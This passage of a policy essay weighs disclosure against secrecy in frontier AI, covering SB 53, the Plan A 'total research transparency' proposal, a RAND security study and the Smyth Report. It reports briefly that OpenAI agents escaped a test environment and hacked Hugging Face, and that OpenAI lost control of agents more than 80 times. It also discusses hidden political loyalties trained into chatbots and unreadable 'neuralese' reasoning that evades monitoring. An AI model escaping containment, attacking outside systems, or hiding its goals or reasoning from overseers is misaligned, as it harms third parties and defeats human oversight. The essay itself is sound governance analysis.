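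Disclosure may also give legislators evidence for later rules. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence in the meantime.

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California Governor Gavin Newsom responded to this and similar incidents in September by ordering new safety proposals (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). By November, his panel had recommended that companies report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days and disclose how much computation they use to automate AI development. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic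 releases* lists these proposals alongside licensed auditors and an emergency shutdown power.

SB 53 is only partly responsible for these incidents becoming public. OpenAI disclosed some of them voluntarily, and outside researchers found others. The law's definition of a reportable incident is so narrow that Newsom asked for proposals to extend it to loss of control. The events of 2026 are good evidence that disclosed incidents lead to new rules, but weaker evidence that SB 53 brings incidents to light.

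### What it takes to deter a breach

These mechanisms restrain a developer only if breaking a promise costs more than it brings in. Suppose a developer gains b from a breach, for example by releasing a model before finishing the tests it promised. Let p be the chance that someone detects the breach, F the fine and R everything else the developer then loses. A developer that cares only about its expected profit will keep its promise when

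p(F + R) > b

SB 53 caps F at $1 million per violation. If p is 0.5 and there are no other losses, the expected cost of a breach is $500,000, so the fine deters only breaches that would gain the company less than that. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million in under eleven minutes.

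A company would earn most of its revenue without a breach, so only the extra revenue counts towards the gain, b. If an early release raised OpenAI's revenue by just 1% for one week, b would be about $9.6 million, ignoring costs. With the chance of detection, p, at 0.5, the fine and other losses together would have to exceed $19.2 million, so the other losses, R, would have to be more than $18.2 million. If p were only 0.1, R would have to be more than $95 million. Whistleblowers and outside experts raise p, which reduces the penalty needed. The state could also fine a company for several violations at once, but with p at 0.5 and no other losses, it would take 20 maximum fines to deter this breach.

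For a company of this size, then, deterrence must come mostly from R, which consists of lawsuits under other laws, lost customers, a lower valuation, employees who leave or refuse to join, and stricter regulation. Some of these losses can begin as soon as a breach becomes public, whereas a company pays the fine only after the attorney general wins a case.

A published promise can expose a company to legal claims outside SB 53. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the company's promises about safety and security deceptive, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported. OpenAI responded that the state appeared to be singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.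 No court has ruled on the allegations.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant, though it could count them differently. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost far more. But giving up profits does not deter breaches by itself, because if the state caught only half of them and took back only the gains, companies would still profit from them on average.

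Investors could impose a much larger loss. OpenAI's latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion, and the company is preparing for a possible public listing. A 0.1% fall in that valuation would be $1.25 billion, or 1,250 times the maximum fine. But nobody has shown that investors would value a company less for breaking its safety framework.

Customers seem less likely to punish a breach. Bommasani and colleagues expect publication and outside verification to create a "race to the top", because a company with worse practices than its competitors would attract more scrutiny. But OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, less than two months after disclosing the Hugging Face attack. Sales might have grown faster without the attack, but there was no obvious boycott. They stalled later in the year, largely because of GPT-6.2's weak debut.

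R is useful only if it falls more heavily on companies that break promises than on companies that admit problems. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that California drew partly on OpenAI's own disclosures for its lawsuit. If honest disclosure brought the same losses as breaking a promise, the threat of R would discourage disclosure too.

### What publication would cost

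Bommasani and colleagues argue that AI companies disclose so little that they could publish much more with minimal loss of security or commercial advantage. This is their answer to the usual objection that publication helps attackers and gives away trade secrets. In their terms, companies have not reached the "Pareto frontier", the point at which society can get more transparency only by giving up some security or commercial advantage. They cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored major developers on how much they disclosed. The average was 47% for information about risks, 31% for measures against those risks and 15% for the effects of models after release.

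Their test for trade secrets is whether competitors already know the fact. If competitors do, a company can publish it and lose little or nothing, while the public learns something new. A company can give more sensitive commercial information to the government, if the government keeps it secure. They would publish a model's general risks but disclose a specific vulnerability only after the people who can fix it have had time to do so. They add that much of the material would take little work to prepare because companies already produce it for internal use.

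This is a strong argument for publishing frameworks and summaries of test results. It is weaker for other material, since a low average score does not show that each missing item is safe to publish. Companies may have left out some items because they were dangerous and others because nothing required their publication. The scores also predate the laws now in force. As companies publish the easy items, the remaining ones are more likely to involve a trade-off between accountability and the risks of disclosure.

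Kokotajlo and Ball try to reduce the downside of disclosure by having a company reveal only that it has reached a new capability, not how. A competitor would still learn that the capability is possible. Kokotajlo and Ball suggest that the federal government's AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the company, but so few companies work at the frontier that competitors could often guess which one it was.

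Supporters also accept some redaction. Anthropic's proposal would let a company withhold trade secrets, confidential business information and anything that would materially compromise public safety or the model's security. The company would have to identify and briefly justify "any redactions or omissions". The word "omissions" could close the gap in SB 53's redaction rule, since it could also cover material the company never wrote into the public version. However, "confidential business information" could cover a great deal, and the proposal does not say who would check the company's justification.

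### Holding developers to their own rules

A framework describes what a company intends to do, but does not prove that its models are safe. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* concluded that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". It rated the law no higher than "partial" on any of ten principles, and gave accountability and safety the lower rating of "vague" because the law requires no independent audit and cannot stop a deployment.

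That slightly understates what SB 53 requires, since large developers must also follow their frameworks and summarise the results of their risk assessments. But supporters largely accept the criticism. Bommasani and colleagues say that transparency is often insufficient without independent verification, and warn that a company could distort the public's understanding even when evidence is available. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They defend it as a source of evidence and a first step, a defence that fails if later steps never come.

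Another problem is that developers write the standard by which others judge them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". The law can even reward vague promises, since OpenAI faces an accusation over risk tiers only because it promised to assign them.

Anthropic answers that tests become outdated within months, so rigid government standards would soon require companies to do the wrong things. It preferred a few minimum requirements that could change as experts came to agree on better methods. This is a reasonable argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because its proposal closely resembled what it was already doing. Two other prominent supporters have since joined companies that these laws cover. Ball is now at OpenAI, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar,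 who co-led the California Report, is at Anthropic.

California's government has moved away from Anthropic's answer. On 18 November, Newsom released recommendations that the state rather than companies should set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Companies would still publish their own frameworks.

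Developers can also weaken a promise after making it, and several have revised their frameworks. Supporters reply that a publication law at least makes the change visible. Anthropic's proposal would require each company to describe in its framework how it can modify the document, and to keep old versions for five years. This would prevent a company from quietly dropping its framework, but not from replacing a strict rule with a loose one.

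In the deterrence inequality, a developer that changes its rule before acting gets the gain b without committing a breach, so F is zero. Only R remains, and only if critics, customers or legislators notice the change and care. A minimum set by the state would limit how far a developer could weaken its rule, because it could not rewrite the minimum. The developer could still promise more than the minimum and later withdraw the extra promise.

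## The case for making nearly all AI research public

In 2024, Kokotajlo wanted AI companies to reveal what their models could do but not how they had built them. He now wants them to publish their methods too. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), which he wrote with five co-authors, recommends a "Plan A" in which the United States and China regulate AI together. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan aims to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything, until 2040. In the scenario, companies would otherwise build it in 2030.

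The plan depends on "total research transparency". Companies would make nearly all their code, experiments and training runs public as the work happened. They would protect only the weights, some of the data and a few other sensitive items.

Neither government trusts the other, so each needs a way to check that the other is keeping the agreement. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the plan's text, describes the first steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them into data centres that both could inspect. The authors expect to find 98.5% of existing chips.

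### How total research transparency would work

Research data centres would host all training and experiments, while separate inference data centres would run finished, approved models for customers. In August 2026, Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and security, that limiting the connections between the chips in an inference data centre would make it extremely inefficient for training. Companies could not easily use one for a secret training run.

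Companies would still own and operate their research data centres, but on shared campuses where American and Chinese auditors made sure that each company logged its work. The logs would go into two internal databases. One would hold the weights, the model's internal activity, some datasets and some training settings, and nobody, including the developer's own staff, could look at it directly. The other would hold everything else, such as code, prompts and the reasoning that AI systems write out as they work. Researchers on the campus could read it freely.

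People elsewhere could request anything in this second database by bidding for space on a connection that carries about one megabyte per second. Whatever they extracted would also go into a free public database.

The connection's limit of one megabyte per second is meant to make it hard to smuggle out weights, but it is weaker than it sounds. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which would pass through in under 12 days. Alexander writes that stealing weights over the network would take decades, but at this speed that is true only of models larger than about 600 terabytes. For smaller models, much of the protection would have to come from the public copy, because a thief would need to hide the weights in traffic that everyone could examine.

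The public could also do research of its own. Anyone could buy computing time in the research data centres and get the same access as a company's researchers. They could experiment on a half-trained model, watch its error rate during a run, or have an AI system search the records and write a report. Ordinary customers' conversations with chatbots would not be published.

### The three alternatives

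The paper compares this design with three others. Under filtered transparency, researchers and chips are inside a guarded boundary with auditors from both countries. Finished weights go to the inference data centres, researchers can enter and leave, and the auditors write reports that both governments approve and may redact before release. If the governments redact little, this comes close to total transparency.

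Keeping algorithms secret requires much stricter security than protecting only the weights. Researchers and auditors live on site and can't leave or send information out, because a researcher can memorise an algorithm and someone could hide weights in a report. The weights still go to the inference data centres. Everyone else has to trust the auditors inside, who can say very little about what they see.

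The last alternative is to ban research that needs large amounts of computing power. Inspectors would check that nobody was doing it, and there would be no new training runs to disclose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict dangerous research and the scale of training, while people keep using today's AI.

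### Who can judge a safety claim

Under Plan A, regulators would have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous, which algorithms to ban and when a developer's safety case is good enough. Most of the experts with the latest evidence now work for the companies that would be regulated. Letting rival companies examine the evidence would help, since each would be glad to report a competitor's recklessness. But they would all be biased against stricter industry-wide rules.

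If the evidence were public, academics, nonprofits and courts could examine it too. Kokotajlo worries that a regulator has only a few people, who may lack expertise or come under a company's influence. Outsiders could also see whether a government was punishing one company for something it allowed another to do.

Ajeya Cotra of METR makes a related argument on the blog Planned Obsolescence, written just after running the evidence-gathering for METR's Frontier Risk Report. METR had to justify in advance why each piece of information it hoped to publish mattered for the risk of misalignment, so it had to work out the structure of its argument first and then write questions to fit. It could ask whether a company's models reasoned in a form that people can't read, and all four companies said no. It could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, although the answer might have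 raised concerns that nobody at METR had thought of.

A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

The companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they had shared. For months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss all the evidence. When the group could talk to other researchers, considerations came up that it had missed.

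Cotra's account deserves weight because METR specializes in outside assessment, and Cotra is describing the limits of METR's own method. It is good evidence that assessors need to ask open questions and discuss the answers widely, but weaker evidence for making everything public, because a larger group of assessors with freer access might have found many of the same things. Cotra expects that a more limited system based on auditing will probably have to suffice, and thinks it could achieve a lot.

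### Hidden goals and risky methods

Another aim of making AI research public is to stop companies and governments from training secret loyalties into AI systems. Kokotajlo's example is a chatbot with 100 million American users that quietly promotes its owner's political views or favourite candidate. An outsider who can only talk to the chatbot may never notice. If the training process were public, there would be a record of how the chatbot came to do this.

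The authors say this "basically kills" the threat, which seems too strong. Their design keeps a significant share of the training data in the database that nobody can view directly, and a developer could hide the relevant examples there. Publishing the code and the rest of the process would still make this harder.

Their third argument concerns the competitive advantage developers can gain from a dangerous method. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, which lets safety staff check it for signs of trouble. A company might get a more capable model by letting it reason in internal numbers instead, which researchers call "neuralese". Many researchers think it would be a shame to lose readable reasoning, but a company that avoids neuralese may fall behind one that develops it, so each has a reason to work on it.

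Under total transparency, a company could see whether any competitor was seriously attempting neuralese. If the company tried it, competitors would see the results immediately, so it would make its own models harder to monitor without gaining a lasting advantage. Under filtered transparency, the company might keep the advantage. It would then also have a reason to persuade the government that neuralese was safer than it looked.

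In the online discussion of the plan, one reader objected that it overlooks the benefit of being first. A company that invents a method can start using it before competitors have adapted their own systems. It could also keep some of its improvements to itself, because large collections of training tasks and software built around particular chips are hard to copy. Another reader expected companies either to cut their research drastically or to move into work that others couldn't use. One of the authors welcomed the prospect of less investment in algorithms, because under the plan progress is meant to come mainly from more computing power.

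### Why the authors accept leaks

Publishing algorithms would help any government or group secretly training AI outside the agreement. The authors estimate that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security. They call these figures very rough, say they are not security experts, and invite such experts to make better estimates.

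If the figures are about right, filtered transparency would protect only about 30% of the algorithmic progress that total transparency would give away. Protecting most of it would require confining the researchers, and the authors doubt that even this would work, because they think it is incredibly difficult to keep algorithms from the most capable state spies.

They accept the leaks because they fear poor regulation more than covert projects. A covert project would have the algorithms but few chips. In the scenario, a secret Chinese project has the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research, so the covert project has about a two-hundredth of the computing power that everyone else devotes to research.

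Kokotajlo guesses that with a tenth of the computing power, research would go about three times slower. If that holds for larger cuts, the covert project would be slower by a factor of

3^(log₁₀ 200) ≈ 12

and would need about 12 years to make a year's progress. That roughly fits Alexander's report that the authors expect a covert project to need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The calculation ignores any help from leaked algorithms, and a different guess about the value of computing power would change the answer a lot.

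The plan would guard against leaks mainly by reducing the number of new algorithms that could leak. The United States and China would steer companies towards larger training runs and improvements that are hard to copy. One reader thought this was far from enough. He argued that if researchers can publish freely, somebody will probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and controlling the giant data centres won't help. He wanted criminal penalties for spreading advanced AI research, as there are for spreading military secrets.

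One of the authors saw some benefit in this but replied that restricting speech would probably make the public worse at judging AI risks and safety cases. Someone else pointed out that if American and Chinese officials both had access to a secret algorithm of this kind, either government could run it without telling the other. The disagreement is partly about how much computing power dangerous AI will need. If it needs very little, the authors' argument for tolerating leaks fails.

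Publication is also irreversible, because a country that leaves an agreement can't make other people forget a published algorithm. A reader raised the related worry that people could use newly published techniques to improve open-weight models, whose weights anyone can already download.

### Property and the American lead

Séb Krier, a former UK government official, called the forced publication of algorithms a bad idea commercially and said Plan A would weaken property rights. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* concedes that the plan "would dramatically cut AI company profits" compared with an unrestricted race. It argues that some of this loss is useful, because secret algorithms are a large part of what companies are racing to obtain.

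Krier also argued that the public would learn less from the algorithms than the authors think, because computing power now contributes relatively more to progress. But if algorithms matter less, companies also lose less by publishing them.

Plan A would face considerable legal obstacles in the United States. xAI went to court over AB 2013's requirement to publish a high-level summary of its training data, and Plan A would go further by requiring companies to publish their code. A court that thought AB 2013 was probably lawful might still find that requirement unlawful.

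The United States would also give up part of its lead. Kokotajlo estimates that American companies are about six months ahead of Chinese ones. Cotra notes that much of the lead comes from computing power, an advantage Plan A would probably also shrink. The authors want more companies and countries to reach the frontier, so that no single government controls the best AI. They expect the leading companies and many parts of the US executive branch to oppose the plan for that reason. They also admit that publishing everything could discourage safety research that makes a company look bad.

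Krier fears that the monitoring would give governments tools for repression. The authors reply that the US government can already see what happens in American data centres if it wants to, and that their plan would let everyone else see it too. This answers concerns about monitoring training better than concerns about monitoring use. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* supports public knowledge of how AI is trained, but objects that governments could physically monitor most of what people and businesses do with AI. The authors reply that the plan would still work if much more of this use were private.

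### An agreement that does not exist

The same essay argues that the proposed agreement is only half designed. In the proposal's scenario, a Chinese company in 2031 finds a way for models to keep learning after release, and everyone sees it. American regulators want a ban but Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents shout, bargain and threaten until they agree. The essay objects that governments sign treaties to get a better procedure than this, and would hesitate to join without one.

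One author replied that they had debated how much structure to propose and would welcome a better idea. The author thought two governments would be better placed if they could see the research, even without a fixed procedure.

Another reader imagined how the system might fail. An Indian company publishes too little about a new training method for others to reconstruct it. The American regulator has 200 staff and a large number of unrelated complaints, and by the time it acts, companies elsewhere have copied the technique. Automatic logs should make incomplete publication rarer, but they wouldn't speed up a government's response.

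China may not want the agreement. The authors expect it to join because it is behind and fears American dominance. According to the essay, Chinese leaders probably don't see their position that way, since China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and much else. The authors reply that whichever country is behind has more reason to want an agreement. That also implies that the leading country has less reason to sign.

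Kokotajlo now thinks the scenario should have begun with serious regulation inside the United States. He told Lawfare such regulation might be easier to pass and would make an agreement with China more likely. If American companies published everything before such an agreement, outsiders could still check their safety cases, and the companies would still see one another's risky methods. But Chinese developers could read all of it without publishing anything themselves, and no agreement would limit the computing power they used to exploit it. The authors tolerate leaks because they expect anyone working in secret to have very few chips.

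## The case for keeping technical detail secret

In reply to Plan A, advocates of technical secrecy argue that better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), reports that the computation needed to bring a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer needs an eighth as much computation for the same performance after two years, and about a 180th after five.

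Suppose the computation needed to match a given model keeps falling at the same rate, and the secret project in Plan A's scenario can read every new algorithm. The project has about a two-hundredth of everyone else's research computing power. After about five years, it could match today's best model with a two-hundredth of the computation that trained it. It would still be behind the leaders, but a model can be dangerous without being the best. This estimate overstates the case for secrecy, because the trend reflects the whole field's progress, much of it published, and would continue even if one company stopped publishing.

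### Four routes to harm

A competitor or hostile state could use a published method to train a dangerous model sooner. Unlike stolen weights, a training method doesn't give them a model they can run at once, but they can use it for every model they build afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the form of post-training that uses human ratings. A company that learned this technique early would have had nothing new to release that day, but it could have improved each later generation of its models if it had the chips, data and engineers to use it.

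The same study cites China's DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models rivalled leading American ones on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the computation, partly because of better algorithms. This is evidence that better algorithms can be valuable, but it does not show how much DeepSeek learned from other companies' publications. The reported cost of $5.6 million covers only V3's final training run, and analysts have put DeepSeek's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

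A less careful developer could copy a capability without the safeguards, even if it intends no harm. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, compare such cases to a biology lab that handles diseases with poor safety standards. Researchers can fix a defect in the technology before they publish, but they can't stop another company from skipping its tests.

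An attacker could learn from published technical detail where the defences are weak. Militaries don't publish the locations of their land mines, because outsiders have little to teach them about where the mines should go. AI developers have a similar problem with filters and detectors. In 2019 a team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles, along with a system for detecting them. When the team used the detector to filter Grover's output, the articles that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of the new ones. Anyone with a copy of the detector could do the same.

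Secrecy is least effective at hiding that an idea works. Once a company releases a model that reasons before it answers, competitors know that the idea is worth copying. But the company has a much better chance of keeping a subtle training trick secret, because the trick may leave no trace in the finished product.

### What it takes to keep an insight secret

RAND had already studied how to protect model weights. Weights are a large file that a company can keep on a few guarded servers, but algorithmic insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages, slides and people's heads. Some of the most valuable insights are very short. Attention is the central mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that someone could give away an idea that important in an overheard phone call or a party conversation.

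The study drew on a workshop and follow-up work with 20 experts. It lists 44 ways to obtain an insight without permission, including bribery, planted job candidates and looking over someone's shoulder. The experts worried most about people, especially employees who reveal something by accident. They thought even an amateur could exploit leaked passwords, badly configured systems or a talkative former employee.

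The study then defines five security levels, each of which includes the measures below it:

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what the developer adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Software that detects intrusions |
| 2 | A professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Sensitive research shared only with teams that need it; encrypted channels; exit procedures for departing staff |
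| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or a disgruntled employee | Formal compartments; no personal devices for AI research; monitoring of staff behaviour |
| 4 | A state-backed team of 100 with a year and up to $10 million | Networks cut off from the internet; shielded rooms; travel limits; reporting of relationships; review of social media posts |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation, with 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion | Security clearances; no remote work on protected insights; living quarters on site |

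The main protection is to divide the research into compartments and let staff see only the parts they need, so one spy or careless employee can't give away everything. At level 2 this is little more than a habit of not sharing widely. At level 5 nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, which seriously handicaps AI research because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

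Many developers may already meet the first two levels, and defence contractors work under something like level 3. Levels 4 and 5 would change a company's daily work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that these levels could take years to prepare and might need government help. Even then, the study says only that level 5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The experts broadly agreed on the benefits and drawbacks of the higher levels, but not on whether the protection was worth the drawbacks.

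The study deliberately takes no position on which insights deserve protection. A method that improves medical reasoning is different from one that makes weapons easier to build, and people disagree about whether the spread of general improvements in AI is good for society. The study therefore can't settle the argument for secrecy, but it does help show what publishing would change. A company at level 2 or 3 should expect capable states to be able to take its methods, so the main effect of publishing them is that everyone else gets them too.

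### Openness and the option to pause

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argues that if developers all have the same algorithms, they will differ mainly in chips and data, and more of them will be close to the lead. The leader would then have less time to make its system safe. Suppose that the controls for a very advanced AI take six months to build and test after the rest of the system works. A developer with a year's lead could finish them and stay ahead, but one with only a month's lead would fall behind, perhaps to a developer that skips the controls.

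The risk grows with the number of competitors. If each independently had a 10% chance of going ahead without adequate controls, the chance that at least one did so would be 19% with two competitors and 65% with ten. Bostrom makes the same point about safety measures that reduce performance. If a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a comfortable lead could choose it.

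This argument assumes that the leading company would use its lead for safety. Secrecy can give a company six spare months, but the company may use them to build a more powerful model.

Bostrom thinks openness about science and code could make the AI race tighter, but he wants developers to share their safety techniques, as long as they don't give away too much else. He also welcomes openness about goals and how a project is governed, because competitors who expect to benefit from each other's success have less reason to cut corners. Openness about capabilities helps governments and the public prepare, but in one simple model it makes the race more dangerous even when nobody learns how to build anything from it.

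In 2017 Bostrom thought that companies could publish research early and stop later, since most of it would have spread anyway by the time the most dangerous systems arrived. But a company that keeps the option to stop publishing can't credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, which is one of the main reasons for openness.

### Why AI may differ from software bugs

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, but withheld the largest version because people might use it to mass-produce fake reviews and news. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, criticised the decision with another argument from that field, that researchers needed access to such tools to guard against them. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show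 that withholding a model was futile.

Shevlane and Dafoe think both sides relied too much on the comparison. They ask how much a publication helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Attackers gain little from a method they would have found anyway or can't use. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. A new idea mostly helps strong research groups that had nearly reached it, code helps less skilled people, and trained weights help those who can't afford to train a model.

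To turn the knowledge into protection, defenders also need a fix and a way to distribute it. This is often easy with software bugs. A programmer can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the bug themselves.

Other flaws are much harder to repair. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks in each building. Disclosing nuclear weapons technology favors attackers even more, since the blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

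Shevlane and Dafoe expect many AI misuses to resemble flaws in physical locks, which are hard to fix, more than software bugs, which are easier to patch, because AI can imitate people. For example, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and hard to give up. Software might detect fake voices, but someone would have to monitor calls and deal with false alarms. Where the main defenders are large technology companies, they may also be able to make the discovery themselves, so publication helps them less.

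Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers deciding whether to publish should ask what they want the whole field to do. Researchers often justify publishing by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing, but Shevlane and Dafoe reply that if everyone reasons this way, everyone will publish.

They tentatively conclude that, for a significant fraction of AI research, publication probably does more to help misuse than to prevent it. They leave out other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and scientific progress, which they say could outweigh the harm. Their framework also gives different answers for different parts of a training run. Only a developer with very many chips can use a recipe for pretraining a frontier model, but small teams could apply a cheap post-training method to a model whose weights are already public.

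### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published a book-length account of how it had built the atomic bomb. Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, wrote it while the work was still secret. Princeton University Press published its own edition in September and sold all 60,000 copies on the first day, according to *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* (Graham, 2025).

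The *Smyth Report* (1945) says that citizens are responsible for their country's policy and can decide wisely only if they are informed. Smyth wrote it for engineers and scientists, who could explain the atomic bomb to everyone else. But General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said in his foreword that the report contained all the scientific information that was safe to release, and that anyone who disclosed more risked severe penalties under the Espionage Act. Smyth later recalled, in an article published by the International Atomic Energy Agency, that an official report had the support of both those who wanted to reveal as much as possible and those who wanted to reveal as little as possible.

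Officials also expected the Soviet Union to learn most of the contents anyway. Groves allowed the book to outline the project but withheld the technical details, which he thought were the real secrets. His critics replied that the outline was what would save another country time.

The historian Michael Gordin judges that the 1940s critics of the Smyth Report were more right than Groves. His account, quoted in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on what the period might teach AI developers, is that the report showed the Soviets the scale of the effort and some of the methods that worked, while its omissions suggested some that didn't. It also gave them a checklist of problems to solve in separating uranium and served as a textbook for thousands of engineers. *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011) recounts that the physicist Leo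 Szilard said the report "clearly indicates the road" other nations would have to take.

The Soviets closely read the Smyth Report, the US government's 1945 account of how it developed the atomic bomb. The August edition included a sentence revealing that an unexpected side effect had nearly stopped the plutonium reactors from working. That sentence was removed from the Princeton edition, but in 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish found it in the Russian translation.

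The book did not explain how to build the bomb itself, but two spies, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, independently gave the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki. That bomb used explosives to compress a plutonium core. The spies also told the Soviets that a simpler design, which fires one piece of nuclear material into another, would fail with plutonium. The Soviets couldn't be sure this information was genuine, so they set up separate teams to check it. They tested a copy of the American bomb on 29 August 1949, although Groves had predicted that the American monopoly would last at least 20 years.

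Historians can't easily tell how much the book helped the Soviets and how much spying did. According to the essay, spying probably saved the Soviets some time, but they could have built a bomb within a few years without it. Graham calls the book a successful misinformation campaign because it dwelt on physics and largely left out the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering, which were harder. The physicist Frank von Hippel objected in a letter that the book was accurate. He agreed that other countries found it useful for teaching, but said they had to work out the details themselves. The omissions may well have slowed the Soviets even if, as Gordin thinks, the outline helped them.

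The Soviet programme also shows how information can undermine physical controls. The United States and Britain had tried to buy up the world's high-quality uranium ore. The Soviets' poorer ore was good enough for making plutonium, and the stolen design let them turn the plutonium into a bomb. Similarly, an algorithm that reduces the need for chips could weaken chip controls. But if progress in AI comes mostly from larger training runs, there may be no short secret as valuable as the bomb design. Some of what the best researchers know, such as which ideas are worth trying, is also hard to steal because they can't fully write it down.

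### The dangers of secrecy

Secrecy can hide recklessness as well as methods. According to the espionage essay, the leaders of the Manhattan Project put avoiding political oversight at home ahead of stopping spies, and Groves worried that leaks might start a dispute that would reach Congress. Compartments make this problem worse because an employee who sees only one part of a project, though she can't steal all of it, is also less likely to notice a danger that involves several parts. RAND's level 2 includes protection for whistleblowers, but this helps only if someone knows enough to report a problem.

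Bostrom adds that developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability. They soon find out if a model can't do a task, but they may see no sign for a long time that it is unsafe, so they need outside critics more for safety than for capability.

Secrecy may also concentrate power. Bostrom illustrates this with a simple model in which building an advanced AI takes k key ideas, and each researcher has each idea at a rate of r per year. The chance that n researchers working alone as a group will have all of them within y years is

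(1 − e^(−rny))^k

Suppose that AI needs three ideas and that a lone researcher has a 9.5% chance of finding each one in a given period. The researcher then has a 0.09% chance of finding all three, while a group of ten has a 25% chance, nearly 300 times as high. If everyone shared their ideas and the winner was whoever found the last one, the group would be only about ten times as likely to win as the lone researcher. Secrecy therefore favours large companies far more than their size alone would. But openness favours whoever owns the most chips, because everyone then has the same algorithms.

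The most practical objection to secrecy is that it may fail. The Manhattan Project could not keep its most important design from Soviet spies, and Plan A expresses doubt that AI companies would do better. But if one state steals a secret, it is still hidden from everyone else. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging publication only by its effect on the most capable attackers, since many others have far less talent and computing power. Even a short delay may be useful, because some insights are valuable for only weeks before competitors find them or something better replaces them. This reply is weakest when the main worry is a rival state with plenty of chips, and protection is also most expensive in that case.

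### What the argument covers

The case for secrecy is strongest for working training recipes, unpublished architectures and the details of how a company guards its weights or monitors its models. It therefore counts against Plan A but hardly against SB 53 or the EU's rules, which don't require companies to publish these things. How much such details help a competitor is an empirical question.

The argument for secrecy is no reason to hide a company's promises, and little reason to hide most test results. A company can publish even the result of a security test without describing the weakness the testers found. Anthropic's redactions in 2026 were partly an attempt to make that kind of distinction.

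Training summaries need more care because they could give competitors an outline to work from, as the Smyth Report did for the Soviets. An account of which approaches a company tried, which it abandoned and which one worked could save a competitor months, even if it contained no code.

Safety methods are the hardest details to classify as publishable or secret. Bostrom wants developers to share them, but a safety method can make models both better behaved and more useful, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. A company that published such a method for the sake of safety would also help its competitors build better products.

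## The case for showing more to auditors and governments than to the public

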